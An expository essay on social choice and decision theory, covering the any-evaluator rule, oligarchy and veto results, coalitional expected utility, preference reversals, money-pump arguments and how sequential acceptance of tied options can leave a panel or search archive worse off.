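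Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that this escape fails once there are at least as many options as evaluators. Their result, as Bossert and colleagues explain, covers complete and acyclic rules that treat all pairs alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. Under any such rule, at least one evaluator can block every strict verdict she disagrees with. Blair and Pollak (1982) don't require the rule to treat all pairs alike, and find that if there are more options than evaluators, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows, the share of pairs that some evaluator can veto approaches 100%.

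The coffee drinker's intransitive ties support Sen's condition less than they may seem to, because they follow a stricter pattern than quasi-transitivity requires. They come from a single scale, with a fixed margin below which she notices no difference. A ranking of this kind is called a semiorder, and Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, prove that Arrow's result still holds if the panel's ranking has to be one.

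If two evaluators with equal power rank four options A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B, they agree only that A beats B and C beats D, so the panel ties every other pair. No single scale with a margin can produce this result. If A is ahead of B by more than the margin, and C is ahead of D by more than the margin, then the higher of A and C must be ahead of both B and D by more than the margin, but here neither option beats both. The coffee example therefore justifies some intransitive ties, but not those that come from disagreement.

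### Must the rule handle every combination of rankings?

Arrow wanted a rule that a group could adopt before knowing its members' preferences. It seems unnecessary to require the rule to handle combinations of rankings that will never arise, and Arrow accepted this for cases where people care only about their own consumption.

The best-known restriction comes from Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks it hot, warm, cold; Mama cold, warm, hot; and Baby warm, hot, cold. Majority voting ranks warm first, hot second and cold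 last.

This makes majority voting an alternative to the any-evaluator rule but doesn't stop the any-evaluator rule from cycling. If only Mama and Baby vote, they agree that warm is better than hot but disagree about whether either is better than cold. The any-evaluator rule then ties cold with both warm and hot but ranks warm strictly above hot. This is a weak cycle, even though both bears have single-peaked preferences.

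### Must the panel rank every pair?

Completeness forces the panel to call a disagreement a tie, so it is a doubtful premise if someone will read the panel's ranking as a report of what the evaluators believe.

The proof, however, uses completeness only at the end, to turn a disagreement into a tie. Weymark proves that an oligarchy remains even if the panel may leave pairs unranked, and Bossert and Suzumura find that completeness does not affect which groups are decisive, as long as strict preferences are transitive. One dissenter can still block any strict verdict on a panel that treats its members equally.

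### Is it a defect that one dissenter can block a verdict?

Treating a vote of 99 to 1 like a vote of 50 to 50 discards a lot of information and makes the panel sensitive to mistakes. If each of ten evaluators judges an obvious pair correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. With a hundred such evaluators, the chance that all are right is below 1%.

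Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power equally and avoiding ties, which Blair and Pollak had also observed for acyclic rankings. If evaluators rank at random without ties, an oligarchy of one never ties two options, an oligarchy of two ties them half the time, an oligarchy of five 94% of the time, and an oligarchy of ten 99.8% of the time. Real evaluators agree more often than random ones, but adding members with a veto can never reduce the number of disagreements.

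One defence is that the veto is limited, since a dissenter can prevent the panel from ranking A above B but can't make it rank B above A. That may be what a panel wants if wrongly discarding an option would be worse than keeping one too many. A committee drawing up a shortlist, for example, might reasonably keep any candidate whom at least one member rates as highly as each rival. The defence is much weaker if the panel has to choose a single winner.

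Even without equal treatment, Gibbard's theorem rules out weighting evaluators' opinions, such as counting an expert's twice as much as a novice's. Each evaluator either belongs to the oligarchy and has a veto, or has no influence when the oligarchy's members all have strict preferences.

The theorems can also be used to argue against their premises. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls the liberum veto oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory". Someone who finds the veto unacceptable can use Sen's proof as a reason to reject one of his conditions, and the proof doesn't favour accepting the veto instead. It supports the rule only for someone more confident in all the premises than in the judgement that 99 votes should outweigh one.

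### Should other options and strength of preference count?

The pair-by-pair condition is an obvious one to reject because it excludes evidence that may be relevant. Gerry Mackie argued in 2003 that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, the condition would require any group ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. But a voter who ranks Nader between Gore and Bush might well have a stronger preference between the two than a voter who ranks them next to each other.

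Iain McLean defended the condition on the separate ground that voting methods without it are easy to manipulate. Under Borda's method, a voter who wants A to beat B can rank B last even if she thinks B is second best. Manipulation is a serious concern in an election but less so on a panel whose members have no stake in the result.

Gibbard's later paper separates two ideas that are easily confused in this condition. Independence means that the group's choice does not depend on preferences about unavailable options. Fixity means that the same group ranking determines every choice, whatever options are available. A panel that recalculates Borda points using only the available options satisfies independence but not fixity, since A may beat B when C is available and lose to B when C is unavailable. This could be acceptable if the panel only has to choose from the available options and never publishes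 a general ranking.

Sen's conditions also leave out strength of preference. Nine evaluators might find A slightly better than B, while the tenth thinks A is dangerously wrong. The any-evaluator rule gives a tie here, as it would if the tenth only slightly preferred B.

Using scores doesn't solve the problem if each evaluator's scores have meaning only on her own scale. Suppose one evaluator gives A and B scores of 9 and 3, and another gives them 6 and 5. The first evaluator's scale can be shifted and compressed until her scores are also 6 and 5, without changing her preferences. If the panel's verdict must stay the same under such changes and depend only on the scores for A and B, it can depend only on which option each evaluator prefers. Sen's conditions then lead to the same rule.

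The scores help only if they are comparable between evaluators, so that a six-point gap from one evaluator shows a stronger preference than a one-point gap from another. Arrow's objection to such comparisons is less plausible for evaluators who share a detailed marking scheme than for citizens comparing their happiness. If the scores are comparable, the panel can rank the options by total score, which gives a transitive ranking without a dictator or any vetoes.

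## The same rule for one person with several utilities or beliefs

A single person can also follow the any-evaluator rule. Someone might put the chance of rain tomorrow anywhere between 40% and 60%. Each probability in that range counts as an evaluator with its own consistent ranking of her options, so she needs a rule for combining the rankings. Decision theorists started from this problem and reached the any-evaluator rule without Sen's assumptions about fair voting.

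### Several beliefs about one decision

Write E_p[u(f)] for the expected utility of option f when the probabilities are p. If a person has a whole set C of probabilities in mind, she could compare f and g in either of these ways:

- Bewley's rule: f ≽ g ⇔ E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for **every** p in C
- Justifiable preferences: f ≽ g ⇔ E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for **some** p in C

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that accepts one option over another only when every probability the person considers favors it. This rule is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. *Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper 2011) characterizes the rule that accepts an option when at least one of those probabilities favors it, which is the any-evaluator rule with probabilities as the evaluators. It ranks every pair but isn't always transitive.

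Suppose a person thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, and values money in proportion to the amount. A bet that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise is worth between $40 and $60 to her, so Bewley's rule doesn't rank it against a sure $45 or a sure $55. Under justifiable preferences, $45 is at least as good as the bet because the chance of rain might be only 40%, and the bet is at least as good as $55 because the chance might be 60%. She still prefers $55 to $45, which completes a weak cycle.

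Lehrer and Teper also consider a person with several sets of probabilities, who accepts f over g if f is preferred under every probability in at least one set. This rule reduces to Bewley's if there is only one set, and to justifiable preferences if each set contains a single probability.

Since all the probabilities share one utility function, sure outcomes are ranked the same way under each of them, so a cycle must include at least one uncertain option. A person with several utilities can also have cycles among sure outcomes.

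### From the axioms of expected utility to the any-evaluator rule

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, work with lotteries, whose probabilities are known, and let the utilities vary instead. They start from the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It states that a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single utility function exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two further conditions:

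- Continuity: if p ≽ q holds for a series of lotteries that get closer and closer to some final pair, it holds for the final pair too.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how she ranks them.

Hara and colleagues weaken transitivity to quasi-transitivity and keep the other three conditions. They prove, for prizes such as all amounts of money between 0 and 1, that there must then be a set V of utility functions for which

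p ≽ q ⇔ E_p[v] ≥ E_q[v] for some v in V

where E_p[v] is the expected value of v under lottery p. This is exactly the any-evaluator rule. An earlier theorem by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok covers the opposite case. Keeping transitivity and giving up completeness leads to the same formula with "every" in place of "some".

A geometric argument explains the result. Independence means that only the change in probabilities from q to p matters, so a person who welcomes a change from one starting point welcomes it from any other. If she welcomes two changes, quasi-transitivity means that she prefers the result of making both to where she started. The changes she welcomes therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains the sum of any two of its members. Flat cuts through the space of changes can carve out any such set, with the whole set on one side of each cut. Each cut corresponds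 to a utility function, which divides the changes into those that raise its expected value and those that don't. She therefore welcomes a change exactly when it raises the expected value of every utility, and completeness makes all other comparisons ties. If her preferences were fully transitive, one utility function would be enough.

Sen's proof starts with a panel and looks for a rule, whereas here the panel is part of the conclusion. Hara and colleagues note that two sets of utilities of the kind in the theorem produce the same preferences only if they contain the same functions, apart from changes of scale and starting point. The theorem shows that a person who meets the conditions behaves as if she had several utilities, not that she actually has them in her head. The conditions may also suit actual groups. In the published version, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) recommend their results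 for groups of distinct individuals that make decisions together, since the preferences of such groups routinely violate transitivity.

Continuity explains why the result is the any-evaluator rule and not Sen's version. Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice*, give an example with two possible states of the world, which serve as the evaluators. Option f pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, while g pays 0 in both. Sen's version strictly prefers f, because it is better in one state and no worse in the other. But if g pays slightly less in the first state and slightly more in the second, each option is better in one state and the preference becomes a tie, however small the change. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues object that strictly preferring f should mean always choosing it, even if the options are described with a tiny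 error. The any-evaluator rule avoids the problem because it treats f and g as tied even before the change.

### A sure amount against a gamble

Hara and colleagues illustrate the rule with money prizes between 0 and 1 and two utilities, *t* and *t*². The first is proportional to the prize, and the second gives extra weight to large prizes, so it favours gambling.

| Option | Expected value of *t* | Expected value of *t*² |
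|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for sure | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 for sure | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Even gamble between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The utility *t* ranks the sure 0.5 at least as high as the gamble, and *t*² ranks the gamble at least as high as the sure 0.6. Both utilities rank 0.6 above 0.5, so the preferences form a weak cycle. But *t* ranks the gamble and 0.5 exactly equal, while *t*² ranks the gamble higher. Sen's version therefore puts the gamble above 0.5 and has no cycle. If the smaller amount were 0.55, the two utilities would rank it and the gamble in opposite orders, and both versions would produce a cycle.

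Every sure amount from 0.5 to about 0.71 ties with the gamble, because *t* ranks the amount at least as high as the gamble and *t*² ranks it no higher. Any two different amounts in this range form a weak cycle with the gamble. A person with only one of these utilities would be indifferent between the gamble and just one sure amount, which is 0.5 for *t* and about 0.71 for *t*².

### Coalitions, vetoes and strict cycles

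Independence has consequences even without completeness, continuity or any form of transitivity. Hara and colleagues prove that it always leads to a rule based on groups of utilities, which they call coalitions:

p ≽ q ⇔ every coalition has a member u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]

A coalition blocks p if all its members strictly prefer q, and p ≽ q holds when no coalition blocks p. The any-evaluator rule has one coalition containing everyone, while under Bewley's rule each evaluator is a coalition by herself. Majority voting among three evaluators also fits the formula, with each pair forming a coalition. The table applies several sets of coalitions to Condorcet's panel, whose three evaluators rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

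| Coalitions | Rule | Result on Condorcet's panel |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Bewley's rule | every pair unranked |
| {1, 2, 3} | any-evaluator rule | three-way tie |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | majority voting | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} | evaluator 1 and at least one other must agree | A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C |

The rule ranks every pair of options if every two coalitions share a member. If two coalitions had no member in common, everyone in one could prefer p to q while everyone in the other preferred q to p. Each coalition would then block the other's choice, leaving the pair unranked. A shared member prevents this because she can't strictly prefer each option to the other.

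Majority voting can produce strict cycles even though any two coalitions share an evaluator. No evaluator belongs to every coalition, and a different coalition supports each step of Condorcet's cycle. If one evaluator belonged to every coalition, a strict preference would always need her agreement, so her own consistency would rule out a strict cycle, as it does under the any-evaluator rule. Evaluator 1 belongs to every coalition in the last row of the table. Evaluators 2 and 3 can't put C above A without her, so the cycle is no longer strict. The ranking is still not quasi-transitive, because A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C.

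Hara and colleagues also prove the converse. If preferences over lotteries are complete, continuous, independent and acyclic, then some set of coalitions with a common member represents them. This resembles the vetoes that Blau and Deb found in acyclic voting rules, but the common member may be a compromise between the original evaluators, because the theorem's coalitions include weighted averages of their members' utilities. Adding these averages doesn't change the preferences, because if q has higher expected utility under two utility functions, it also does under any weighted average of them.

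For example, suppose evaluator 1 scores answers by accuracy, evaluator 3 by brevity, and evaluator 2 by the average of the two scores. The coalition of evaluators 1 and 3 then includes evaluator 2's utility as an average of theirs, and evaluator 2 belongs to the other two majority coalitions, so all three have that utility in common. When evaluators 1 and 3 agree, evaluator 2 agrees with them, and when they disagree, evaluator 2 casts the deciding vote, so majority voting always gives evaluator 2's ranking and never cycles.

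A common member also makes it easier to find an unbeaten option, because nothing can beat her favourite lottery without her agreement. If she can choose any lottery over a fixed set of prizes, one of her favourites always gives a single prize for certain. Hara and colleagues extend the argument to games by replacing each player with a common member of that player's coalitions. Any Nash equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium of the original, because no player strictly prefers to deviate.

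*Coalitional strategic games* uses the same representation for players whose preferences may include strict cycles. Even with such cycles, an equilibrium exists whenever each player has only two pure strategies.

### Preference reversals

In 1968, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed a pattern in which people prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one but ask a higher price for the unlikely one. David Grether and Charles Plott studied this pattern in detail in 1979 and argued that a person who has preferences and acts on them would put the higher price on the option she prefers.

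Someone who follows the any-evaluator rule cannot show this pattern. Hara and colleagues define her minimum selling price for a lottery as the amount above which she strictly prefers the money to the lottery. Suppose she prefers p to q. If she also prefers some sure amount to p, she prefers that amount to q by quasi-transitivity. So she can't ask less for p than for q.

Acyclicity alone does allow reversals. Hara and colleagues show this with two coalitions that share a member, like those in the last row of the table above. A simplified version has three options:

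- A: $10 for sure
- B: a 90% chance of $20
- C: a 30% chance of $100

Each evaluator's utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for $100. The utilities of $10 and $20 are 0.85 and 0.9 for evaluator 1, 0.1 and 0.5 for evaluator 2, and 0.095 and 0.1 for evaluator 3.

| Evaluator | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.30 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.30 | C, A, B |

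These are the rankings on Condorcet's panel, and the person again strictly prefers one option to another only when evaluator 1 and at least one other evaluator do. She prefers B to C. She also prefers $10 to B, so her minimum selling price for B is below $10. Evaluators 2 and 3 both prefer C to $10, so her minimum selling price for C is at least $10.

Hara and colleagues conclude that Grether and Plott's principle is misleading, and that experimenters shouldn't infer preferences from prices. The person in the example never has a strict cycle and can always find an unbeaten option. But the example shows only that such preferences could exist. Several economists have argued that the reversals come from violations of independence instead, though Hara and colleagues cite later experiments that suggest a deeper cause.

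### Why diversification can fail

In ordinary expected utility theory, a risk-averse investor who is indifferent between several assets likes any mixture of them at least as much as each asset alone. Hara and colleagues show that under the any-evaluator rule this still holds for two assets if every utility is increasing and concave, the usual mathematical description of risk aversion. If the investor is indifferent between x and y, at least one utility ranks y at least as high as x. Because that utility is concave, it also ranks any mixture of the two at least as high as x, and the rule requires only one such utility.

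The argument fails with three assets. Suppose x pays 1/8 for certain, y pays 1/2 with probability 5/8, and z pays 1 with probability 3/8. One utility, v, equals the amount of money, *t*. The other, u, is 4*t* for amounts up to 1/8 and (4*t* + 3)/7 above that, so it rises seven times as fast below 1/8 as above it.

| Holding | Expected value of u | Expected value of v |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.500 | 0.125 |
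| y | 0.446 | 0.313 |
| z | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One third x, two thirds z | 0.417 | 0.292 |

The two utilities rank assets x, y and z in opposite orders, so the investor is indifferent between any two of them. But both utilities rank y above the mixture of x and z, so she strictly prefers y to the mixture. She still does when the mixture includes a small amount of y.

The two-asset argument would need a utility that ranks both x and z at least as high as y. Here u ranks only x above y, and v ranks only z above y. Asset y is second under both utilities, and mixing x and z gives something that both rank below y. A person with either utility alone would never face this problem, so the investor's risk aversion does not cause it.

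### Combining "for every" and "for some"

*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) uses one utility and several sets of beliefs, and combines the "for every" and "for some" tests in both orders. In the first order, f passes against g if at least one set contains only beliefs under which f ranks at least as high as g. In the second, f passes if every set contains at least one such belief.

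Besides completeness, they study a weak form of transitivity called constant-bound transitivity. If a sure outcome x is at least as good as f, and f is at least as good as a sure outcome y, then x must be at least as good as y. The rain bet violates this condition under justifiable preferences, because $45 is at least as good as the bet and the bet is at least as good as $55.

Nakamura and Yanagita find that preferences in their framework are complete exactly when some collection of belief sets represents them by the rule "accept f if it passes either test". These preferences satisfy constant-bound transitivity exactly when the rule is "accept f if it passes both tests".

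To satisfy both conditions, the person has to average the margins by which f passes or fails. With one set of beliefs, these are f's smallest and largest advantages over g in expected utility. The rain bet's smallest and largest advantages over $55 are −$15 and $5, which average −$5, so she prefers the $55. Its advantages over $45 are −$5 and $15, which average $5, so she prefers the bet. She now ranks $55 first, the bet second and $45 last, which removes the cycle.

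Nakamura and Yanagita prove that when there are only two possible states, such as rain and no rain, these two conditions always lead to ordinary expected utility. The person then behaves as if the chance of rain were 50%.

With three states, however, averaging can produce even strict cycles. Suppose a person considers every probability distribution over three states possible, and has these options:

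| Option | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Utility in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A's advantage over B is 3 in the first state, −1 in the second and −2 in the third, so the average of the largest and smallest is 0.5. That average is also 0.5 for B over C and for C over A, which makes A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The any-evaluator rule would treat all three as tied. Constant-bound transitivity doesn't prevent the cycle because it applies only when both ends of the comparison are sure outcomes.

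Nakamura and Yanagita show that when "some set, every belief" defines the preferences, constant-bound transitivity holds exactly when every two sets share a belief. If x is at least as good as f under every belief in one set, and f is at least as good as y under every belief in another, then x is at least as good as y under the shared belief. In Hara and colleagues' theorem, which uses "every coalition, some member", the same overlap gives completeness instead.

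### Judgement and defensible choice

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that the same person can use both Bewley's rule and justifiable preferences. Bewley's rule describes which options she judges to be better, while justifiable preferences describe which choices she could defend. Her judgements may be incomplete, but she still has to choose, and when she judges neither f nor g to be better, she may choose either.

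They adapt an example from the economist David Kreps. A consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, because he gets more of both, but he can't compare either with 20 cans and 6 bottles. If he had to choose, he might take 3 cans and 10 bottles over 20 cans and 6 bottles on one occasion, and 20 cans and 6 bottles over 4 cans and 11 bottles on another. His choices then form a weak cycle, although his judgements are transitive.

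This reading helps answer the objection that disagreement is not the same as a tie, because a tie here means only that the person could defend choosing either option, whether or not the two are equally good. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore see no strong reason to expect the choices to be transitive.

The two relations also determine each other. Given the judgements, f is a defensible choice over g unless g ranks strictly higher under every belief. To recover the judgements from choices, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the transitive core. It ranks f at least as high as g if every option that is defensible over f is also defensible over g, and f is defensible over every option that g is defensible over. They prove that this recovers the original judgements when the options include all mixtures and the sure outcomes don't have both a best and a worst.

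The method can go wrong when there are only a few options. In the earlier example of the long and short answers, the any-evaluator rule ranked A above B and tied C with both. The transitive core of this ranking places C between A and B, even though one evaluator ranked C first and the other ranked it last.

The same pair of relations appears in robust ordinal regression, a method in decision analysis. An analyst asks a client to compare a few options, then collects all the scoring functions of a chosen type that fit the answers. If every function ranks f at least as high as g, the analyst concludes that the client necessarily prefers f. If only some do, the analyst concludes that the client possibly prefers f. The evaluators here are the scoring functions, which are competing descriptions of one person. Further answers can rule out some of these functions, so some ties may disappear.

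Justifiable preferences treat every belief as an equally good defence, however far-fetched. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which each belief p has a cost *c*(p), and less plausible beliefs cost more:

f ≽ g ⇔ E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] + *c*(p) for some p in C

In the rain example, suppose a 50% chance costs nothing and each percentage point away from it costs $1. At 60%, the bet is worth $5 more than a sure $55, but the cost is $10, and no other probability in the range does better. She can no longer defend choosing the bet over $55, or $45 over the bet, so the cycle disappears. If each point cost only 50 cents, a 60% chance would be just enough to defend choosing the bet over $55, and the cycle would return.

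Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues had earlier paired Bewley's rule with a more cautious rule for choice, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over the set of beliefs. Each option gets a single score, so the ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates independence. The bet on rain and an opposite bet that pays $100 if it stays dry are each worth $40 in the worst case, so they tie. An equal mixture of the two is worth $50 whatever the weather, so the person strictly prefers it to either bet, whereas independence requires a tie.

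## What the cycle does when options are accepted one at a time

A tie under the any-evaluator rule may mean only that the panel could defend choosing either option. But if the panel holds one option at a time and replaces it whenever any evaluator prefers a new one, a series of defensible choices can lead to a result that nobody would defend.

Suppose a panel's two evaluators each score every option, and (10, 10) stands for an option that gets 10 points from each. The panel holds (10, 10) when (11, 1) arrives. Evaluator 1 prefers (11, 1), so the panel switches to it. Then (2, 2) arrives, and the panel switches again because evaluator 2 prefers 2 points to 1. The panel now holds an option that both evaluators score far below the one it started with. These three options form a weak cycle with the same structure as the one with the long and short answers.

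### From any scores to any others in two acceptances

If every pair of scores is available, the panel can move from any option (*a*, *b*) to any other option (*c*, *d*) in at most two acceptances.

1. The panel receives (*a* + 1, *d* − 1). Evaluator 1 prefers this to (*a*, *b*), because *a* + 1 is more than *a*.
2. The panel receives (*c*, *d*). Evaluator 2 prefers this to (*a* + 1, *d* − 1), because *d* is more than *d* − 1.

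The proof puts no condition on the target, so the target can be worse for both evaluators by any margin. The result also holds for larger panels, because two members can fill these roles whatever scores the others give. A single evaluator cannot be led to a worse option, because their score rises with every acceptance.

Giving the scale a top and a bottom changes little. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the panel can't leave (10, 10), because nobody can prefer anything to it, and can't move to (1, 1), because nobody can prefer it to anything. From any option except (10, 10), the panel can still reach any target except (1, 1) in at most three acceptances. For example, it can go from (10, 5) to (9, 6), then (10, 1), then (1, 2). Both exceptions disappear if the panel also accepts a newcomer that an evaluator ranks level with the current option, as the any-evaluator rule allows. The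 panel can then move from (10, 10) to (10, 1), which evaluator 1 ranks level, and from (10, 1) to (1, 1), which evaluator 2 ranks level.

The assumption that every pair of scores is available is less realistic. The option in the middle has to be very good for one evaluator and very bad for the other, and may not exist if the evaluators broadly agree. But limited disagreement may only slow the decline. Suppose the two scores for an option never differ by more than 3 points. The panel can't then fall from (10, 10) to (2, 2) in two acceptances, but it can go from (10, 10) to (11, 8), (9, 9), (10, 7) and then (8, 8). Every two acceptances lower both scores by a point, so the panel reaches (2, 2) after 16 acceptances.

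### The order of arrival decides the result

The table shows which option a panel ends up with when the three options from the first example arrive in different orders. The panel starts with the first option to arrive. The last column shows the result for a stricter panel, which switches only if both evaluators prefer the new option.

| Order of arrival | Switches if either evaluator prefers the newcomer | Switches only if both do |
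|---|---|---|
| (10, 10), (11, 1), (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (10, 10) |
| (10, 10), (2, 2), (11, 1) | (11, 1) | (10, 10) |
| (11, 1), (10, 10), (2, 2) | (10, 10) | (11, 1) |
| (11, 1), (2, 2), (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (11, 1) |
| (2, 2), (10, 10), (11, 1) | (11, 1) | (10, 10) |
| (2, 2), (11, 1), (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |

Each of the three options can win under the permissive procedure, and the option considered last wins in five of the six orders. It loses only when every evaluator prefers the option the panel currently holds, which becomes rarer as the panel grows.

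If the options keep coming back, the panel never settles on one. Suppose it is repeatedly offered one of the two options it doesn't hold, with equal probability. In the long run it holds (10, 10) half the time, (11, 1) a third of the time and (2, 2) a sixth of the time.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. Cohen, in *Social Choice*, considers at least three people voting on options that vary continuously in two respects, such as spending on guns and on butter. In almost all such cases, every option would lose a majority vote to some other option. Successive votes can also lead from any option to any other, including one that is worse for everybody, so the result depends on things such as the order of decisions. With finitely many options, the any-evaluator rule, unlike majority voting, always leaves at least one unbeaten, but a panel that acts on ties can abandon that option as easily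 as any other.

### The money-pump argument

Philosophers and economists use a similar sequence of trades to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the classic version in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she starts with B, she will pay a little to exchange it for A, then a little more to exchange A for C, and a little more to exchange C for B. She then has B again but less money, and the trader can repeat the sequence.

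This version needs a strict cycle, which the any-evaluator rule never produces from complete and consistent rankings, but a second version needs only a weak cycle. The panel swaps (10, 10) for (11, 1) and then for (2, 2), both for free. Both evaluators would now pay to have (10, 10) back. If the price is worth one point to each of them, they end up with their original option and are each a point worse off.

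The trader doesn't even need to charge a fee. Let A be the panel's option, with scores of (10, 10), let A⁻ be a slightly damaged copy with scores of (9, 9), and let C be (11, 1). The argument then has five premises:

1. The panel ranks C level with A and A⁻ level with C, but ranks A above A⁻.
2. It accepts any option that it ranks at least as high as the one it holds.
3. It judges each offer by comparing only those two options, whatever it held before and whatever may come next.
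4. C arrives first and A⁻ second.
5. A panel that gives up an option for a worse copy of it has chosen badly.

The first four premises imply that the panel ends up with A⁻, and the fifth implies that something is wrong with how it chooses.

A panel has good reason to look for a mistake in the other premises of the money-pump argument before drawing the usual conclusion that its ranking is at fault. *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) states that Suzumura's ban on loops with a strict step is necessary and sufficient for avoiding a money pump. For a panel that ranks every pair, this ban amounts to full transitivity, which under Arrow's other conditions requires a dictator.

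The fifth premise may seem to treat a panel too much like a person. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people don't usually call intransitive group choices irrational, and cite Peter Fishburn's 1970 argument that transitivity is an unreasonable general requirement for groups because majority voting violates it. According to Cohen, James Buchanan went further and thought that demanding consistency would discourage groups from adopting policies provisionally, testing them and replacing them.

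These arguments may excuse a group for moving back and forth between options, but they are a poor defence of exchanging A for A⁻. Each evaluator loses by her own standards, so the objection holds even if the panel has no interests of its own. The defence is weaker still if the panel acts for somebody else. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that when several doctors choose a treatment for one patient, only the patient's welfare is at stake, so the doctors' choices should perhaps meet the standards for an individual.

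### Does a tie require a swap?

The second premise is easier to reject because a tie permits the panel to switch but doesn't require it to. The panel could keep its current option unless every evaluator prefers the new one. Every switch would then raise every evaluator's score, so the panel could never end up with an option that any evaluator ranks below the starting one. The ranking and its weak cycle would be unchanged, so the loss comes from acting on ties. The result that Suzumura's condition is necessary therefore holds only for a chooser who accepts ties.

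The panel has to reject every tie. If it decided each tie by a coin toss, it would still go from (10, 10) to (11, 1) and then to (2, 2) a quarter of the time when the options arrived in that order.

A drawback of consistent refusal is that it gives the option already in place a large advantage. A panel holding (10, 10) would turn down (1000, 9). The last column of the table shows that the order of arrival still matters, although (2, 2) never wins.

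In *Some Theoretical Properties of Evolutionary Algorithms under Partially Ordered Fitness Values*, Rudolph shows that one of his procedures eventually holds only unbeaten solutions, with probability 1, if there are finitely many possible solutions and each always has some chance of being proposed next. In this procedure, a new solution can replace an existing one only by beating it outright. If neither beats the other, the new solution can only fill an empty place. Reaching a set of unbeaten solutions may take a long time, and the result doesn't determine which of them will survive.

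### Would a foresighted panel refuse the first swap?

A panel that knows which options are coming can reject the third premise. Suppose both evaluators know that (11, 1) will arrive first, (2, 2) second, and nothing after that. If they hold (11, 1) when (2, 2) arrives, evaluator 2 will insist on switching. If they still hold (10, 10), neither will want to switch. The first decision is therefore between ending with (2, 2) and ending with (10, 10), so even evaluator 1 should want to refuse (11, 1), the option they like best.

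This works only if the evaluators are fairly sure of the second offer. Suppose evaluator 1 maximises her expected score and thinks that (2, 2) will arrive with probability *p*. Accepting (11, 1) gives her 11 − 9*p* points on average. If *p* is below 1/9, this is more than 10, so she would ask for the swap, and her vote is enough under the permissive procedure. The panel would then lose heavily if (2, 2) did arrive.

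### Can the evaluators bargain?

Evaluator 1 gains one point from the first swap and evaluator 2 loses nine, so a deal could leave both better off than the swap would. If evaluator 2 can give evaluator 1 something worth two points to each of them in return for keeping (10, 10), they end up with 12 and 8, which both prefer to (11, 1).

They may not need a payment. Evaluator 2 can threaten to call for (2, 2) if evaluator 1 calls for (11, 1). The threat is credible because carrying it out would raise evaluator 2's score from 1 to 2. It gives evaluator 1 a reason not to call for (11, 1), since she would end up with 2 points when she could have kept 10. But the threat works only if (2, 2) is available after evaluator 1 calls for (11, 1), and evaluator 1 knows this.

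Bargaining becomes harder as the panel grows, because any member can start a swap alone. An agreement among nine of ten evaluators does not stop the tenth from starting one. If the evaluators are scores rather than people, such as measures of cost and weight, nobody can make a deal or think ahead.

### Deterioration in multi-objective search

Computer programs that search for good designs often have to compare them on several measures, each of which acts as an evaluator. A program designing a bridge, for example, might compare cost, weight and strength. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. There are often too many undominated designs to keep, so the program stores a limited number in an archive and decides which to discard as new ones arrive.

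*Multi-Objective Archiving* (Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao, 2023) shows how a common method of maintaining a limited archive of solutions can make the archive worse. The program discards dominated solutions first. If the archive is still too full, it discards solutions from the most crowded regions to keep a varied selection. In the paper's example, the archive has room for three solutions and contains *a*, *b* and *c*. A new solution *d* arrives in a less crowded position than *b*, so the program discards *b*. Then *e* arrives in a less crowded position than *d*, so the program discards *d*. But *b* dominates *e*, so the new archive of *a*, *e* and *c* is worse than the original. The program could not detect this because it no longer had *b* to compare with *e*.

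Here *b*, *d* and *e* correspond to (10, 10), (11, 1) and (2, 2). The archive holds several solutions and uses crowding to decide between undominated ones, whereas the panel accepts every newcomer that some evaluator prefers. But in both procedures, a newcomer can replace something it doesn't beat, and a later newcomer can then be worse on every measure than what the first one replaced.

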